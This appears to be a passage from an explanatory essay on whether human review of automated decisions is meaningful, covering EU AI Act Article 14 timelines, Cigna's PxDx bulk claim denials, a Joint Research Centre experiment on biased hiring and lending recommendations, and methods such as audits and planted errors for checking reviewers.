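None of these obligations applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed that date in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The two-person rule takes effect on the earlier date.

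The Act probably would not cover a system as simple as PxDx, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Bulk signing would be just as harmful with such software, so the exclusion seems poorly chosen if the aim is meaningful human review.

Article 14 also says more about what overseers should be able to do than about whether they will do it, and overseers who know about automation bias may still be affected by it. More generally, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) criticizes governance frameworks for saying little about whether a person can realistically meet the requirements at each decision.

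### Can a review requirement do harm?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these rules can do more harm than good. He cites evidence that people are poor at overseeing algorithms. If that is right, requiring oversight does not remove the risk of inaccurate, unfair or inflexible decisions. But it reassures people that somebody has dealt with the risk, so agencies can adopt flawed algorithms with less scrutiny and avoid responsibility for the results.

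The argument depends on two claims, that human review catches few errors and that having it makes people demand less of the algorithm. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good in some settings, such as permission prompts, but not in all. In the project by Zhu and colleagues, for example, human decisions seemed to stop some flawed studies. The second claim is plausible but harder to test, because we would need to know what an agency would have done without the rule. The agency might have dropped the algorithm, or used it without review.

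In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) concludes more narrowly that governments should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. He overstates the problem when he says that the Act does not consider human error in supervision, since the draft already mentioned automation bias. However, mentioning automation bias is not the same as testing whether overseers can cope with it. Walter's standard seems right for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to use, but it would be too strict if it meant removing human review wherever nobody has proved that review works.

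One reason for keeping a human reviewer is accountability. Tate and Yang note that an AI tool can't be held responsible for its decisions, so responsibility falls to people, usually the organisation that uses it. A named doctor on a denial letter gives the patient, a regulator or a court someone to question. Maryland regulators said that if Cigna's doctors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, complying with state law would be difficult. The regulators would have had no such standard to apply if the law had let the software decide alone.

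A person can also correct a decision that follows the rule but is wrong for the patient, as van Terheyden's outside reviewer did. That reviewer didn't work for Cigna and reviewed a single disputed case with the full medical record. Those are much better conditions for a check than a batch of 50 cases.

But appeals help only the people who make them, and Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to about 15,000 appeals, and nobody would review the other 285,000 again unless doctors resubmitted the claims. Appeals are a good reason to have human reviewers somewhere in the process, but they don't make up for careless review at the start.

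Green's objection is strongest when an organisation cites the presence of a reviewer as evidence that its system is safe. It is weaker against giving people a right to human review, which can be worth having even if the reviewer misses many errors. The law could keep that right and also require the organisation to measure how well its reviewers do.

### Overseers of a biased recommendation

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and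 decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

The researchers split participants into three groups. The first chose without help. The second saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. Participants who saw recommendations knew which kind of AI they came from, and the researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

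| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Gender bias in their choices | Against men | None apparent | Against women |
| Nationality bias in their choices | Against Italians | Not reduced | Against Italians |

Despite the warning, participants were no less likely to follow the biased AI than the fair one. This suggests that rules may not work if they rely on overseers being aware of a problem. Article 14 is slightly different because it calls for overseers to be aware of their own tendency to over-rely on AI.

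However, participants chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when it graded the two applicants clearly differently. Choosing at random would give 50%, so they were not rubber-stamping the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time.

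So a biased recommendation can change the overall pattern of decisions even when people mostly ignore it. In 100 close decisions, recommendations that slightly favour one group might change only five, but all five would favour that group. None of the five would look like an error, even to a careful reviewer.

Human oversight probably reduced the AI's bias considerably, because people followed its advice so weakly. The experiment didn't test this directly, as it had no condition in which the AI decided alone. People also weakened the effect of the fair AI's advice, partly in favour of the kinds of applicant they already preferred. The stakes were a few euros and the applicants were strangers doing arithmetic, so real recruiters might behave differently. In interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for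 clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Telling review from signature

To check whether its reviewers are really reviewing, an organisation could start with the time they spend on each item, which most software records automatically. If reading a claim and the relevant policy takes at least 20 seconds, a doctor who averages 1.2 seconds can't be reading them. Longer times are much weaker evidence, because the reviewers in Beck and colleagues' study spent about as long on the wrong suggestions as on the correct ones, and someone may leave a file open while doing something else. Averages also hide variation, since a doctor could read one claim in ten properly and skip the rest. If the organisation set a minimum time, reviewers could easily meet it by waiting.

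Reversal rates are closer to what matters but hard to interpret. One such rate is how often reviewers reject the machine's recommendation. If it is low, reviewers may not be looking, or the machine may usually be right. The 97% approval rate for AI agents' commands is ambiguous in the same way. Setting a target for rejections would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting items at random.

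The other measure is how often someone later overturns the decision. ProPublica reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mainly older people, appealed about one in five denials of advance approval, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These were not PxDx claims, but they show how little the overturn rate reveals about the share of denials that were wrong. Out of every 100 denials, about 16 were overturned, four were upheld and 80 were never appealed. If every successful appeal exposed a wrong denial, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. If only 5% were appealed, with the same success rate, the range would be 4% to 99%. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true figure is probably nearer the bottom of each range. Some appeals also succeed because the patient sends new information, so the first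 reviewer may not have made a mistake.

Having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials, with the full records, would avoid most of this problem. If they found that 30 of 300 denials were wrong, the organisation could estimate the error rate at 10%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. This would cost far more than counting appeals, and these doctors would also make mistakes.

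Planting known errors is the most direct way to test whether reviewers catch them. An insurer could add claims whose codes don't match but whose records clearly justify the treatment, and count how many the doctors refuse to deny. It would also need to include some proposed denials known to be correct, because a doctor who refused to deny anything would catch every planted error. If the doctors can't open the records, they will miss nearly all of the planted claims however hard they try. The insurer would then need to find out whether the cause was lack of access, lack of time or carelessness before blaming anyone.

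The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. Reviewers may also learn to recognise test cases, or be more careful if they know they are being tested. Small tests are also imprecise. If a doctor catches 14 of 20 planted errors (70%), the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The organisation must also remove every planted claim afterwards so that no real patient receives a false denial.

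Planted errors would not have revealed the bias in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, because it appeared only across many decisions. A recruiter can't tell from 12 choices that they keep favouring men, but their employer may be able to tell from 1,000. To detect this kind of bias, an organisation has to compare outcomes between groups of similar applicants. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuous monitoring of this kind, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.
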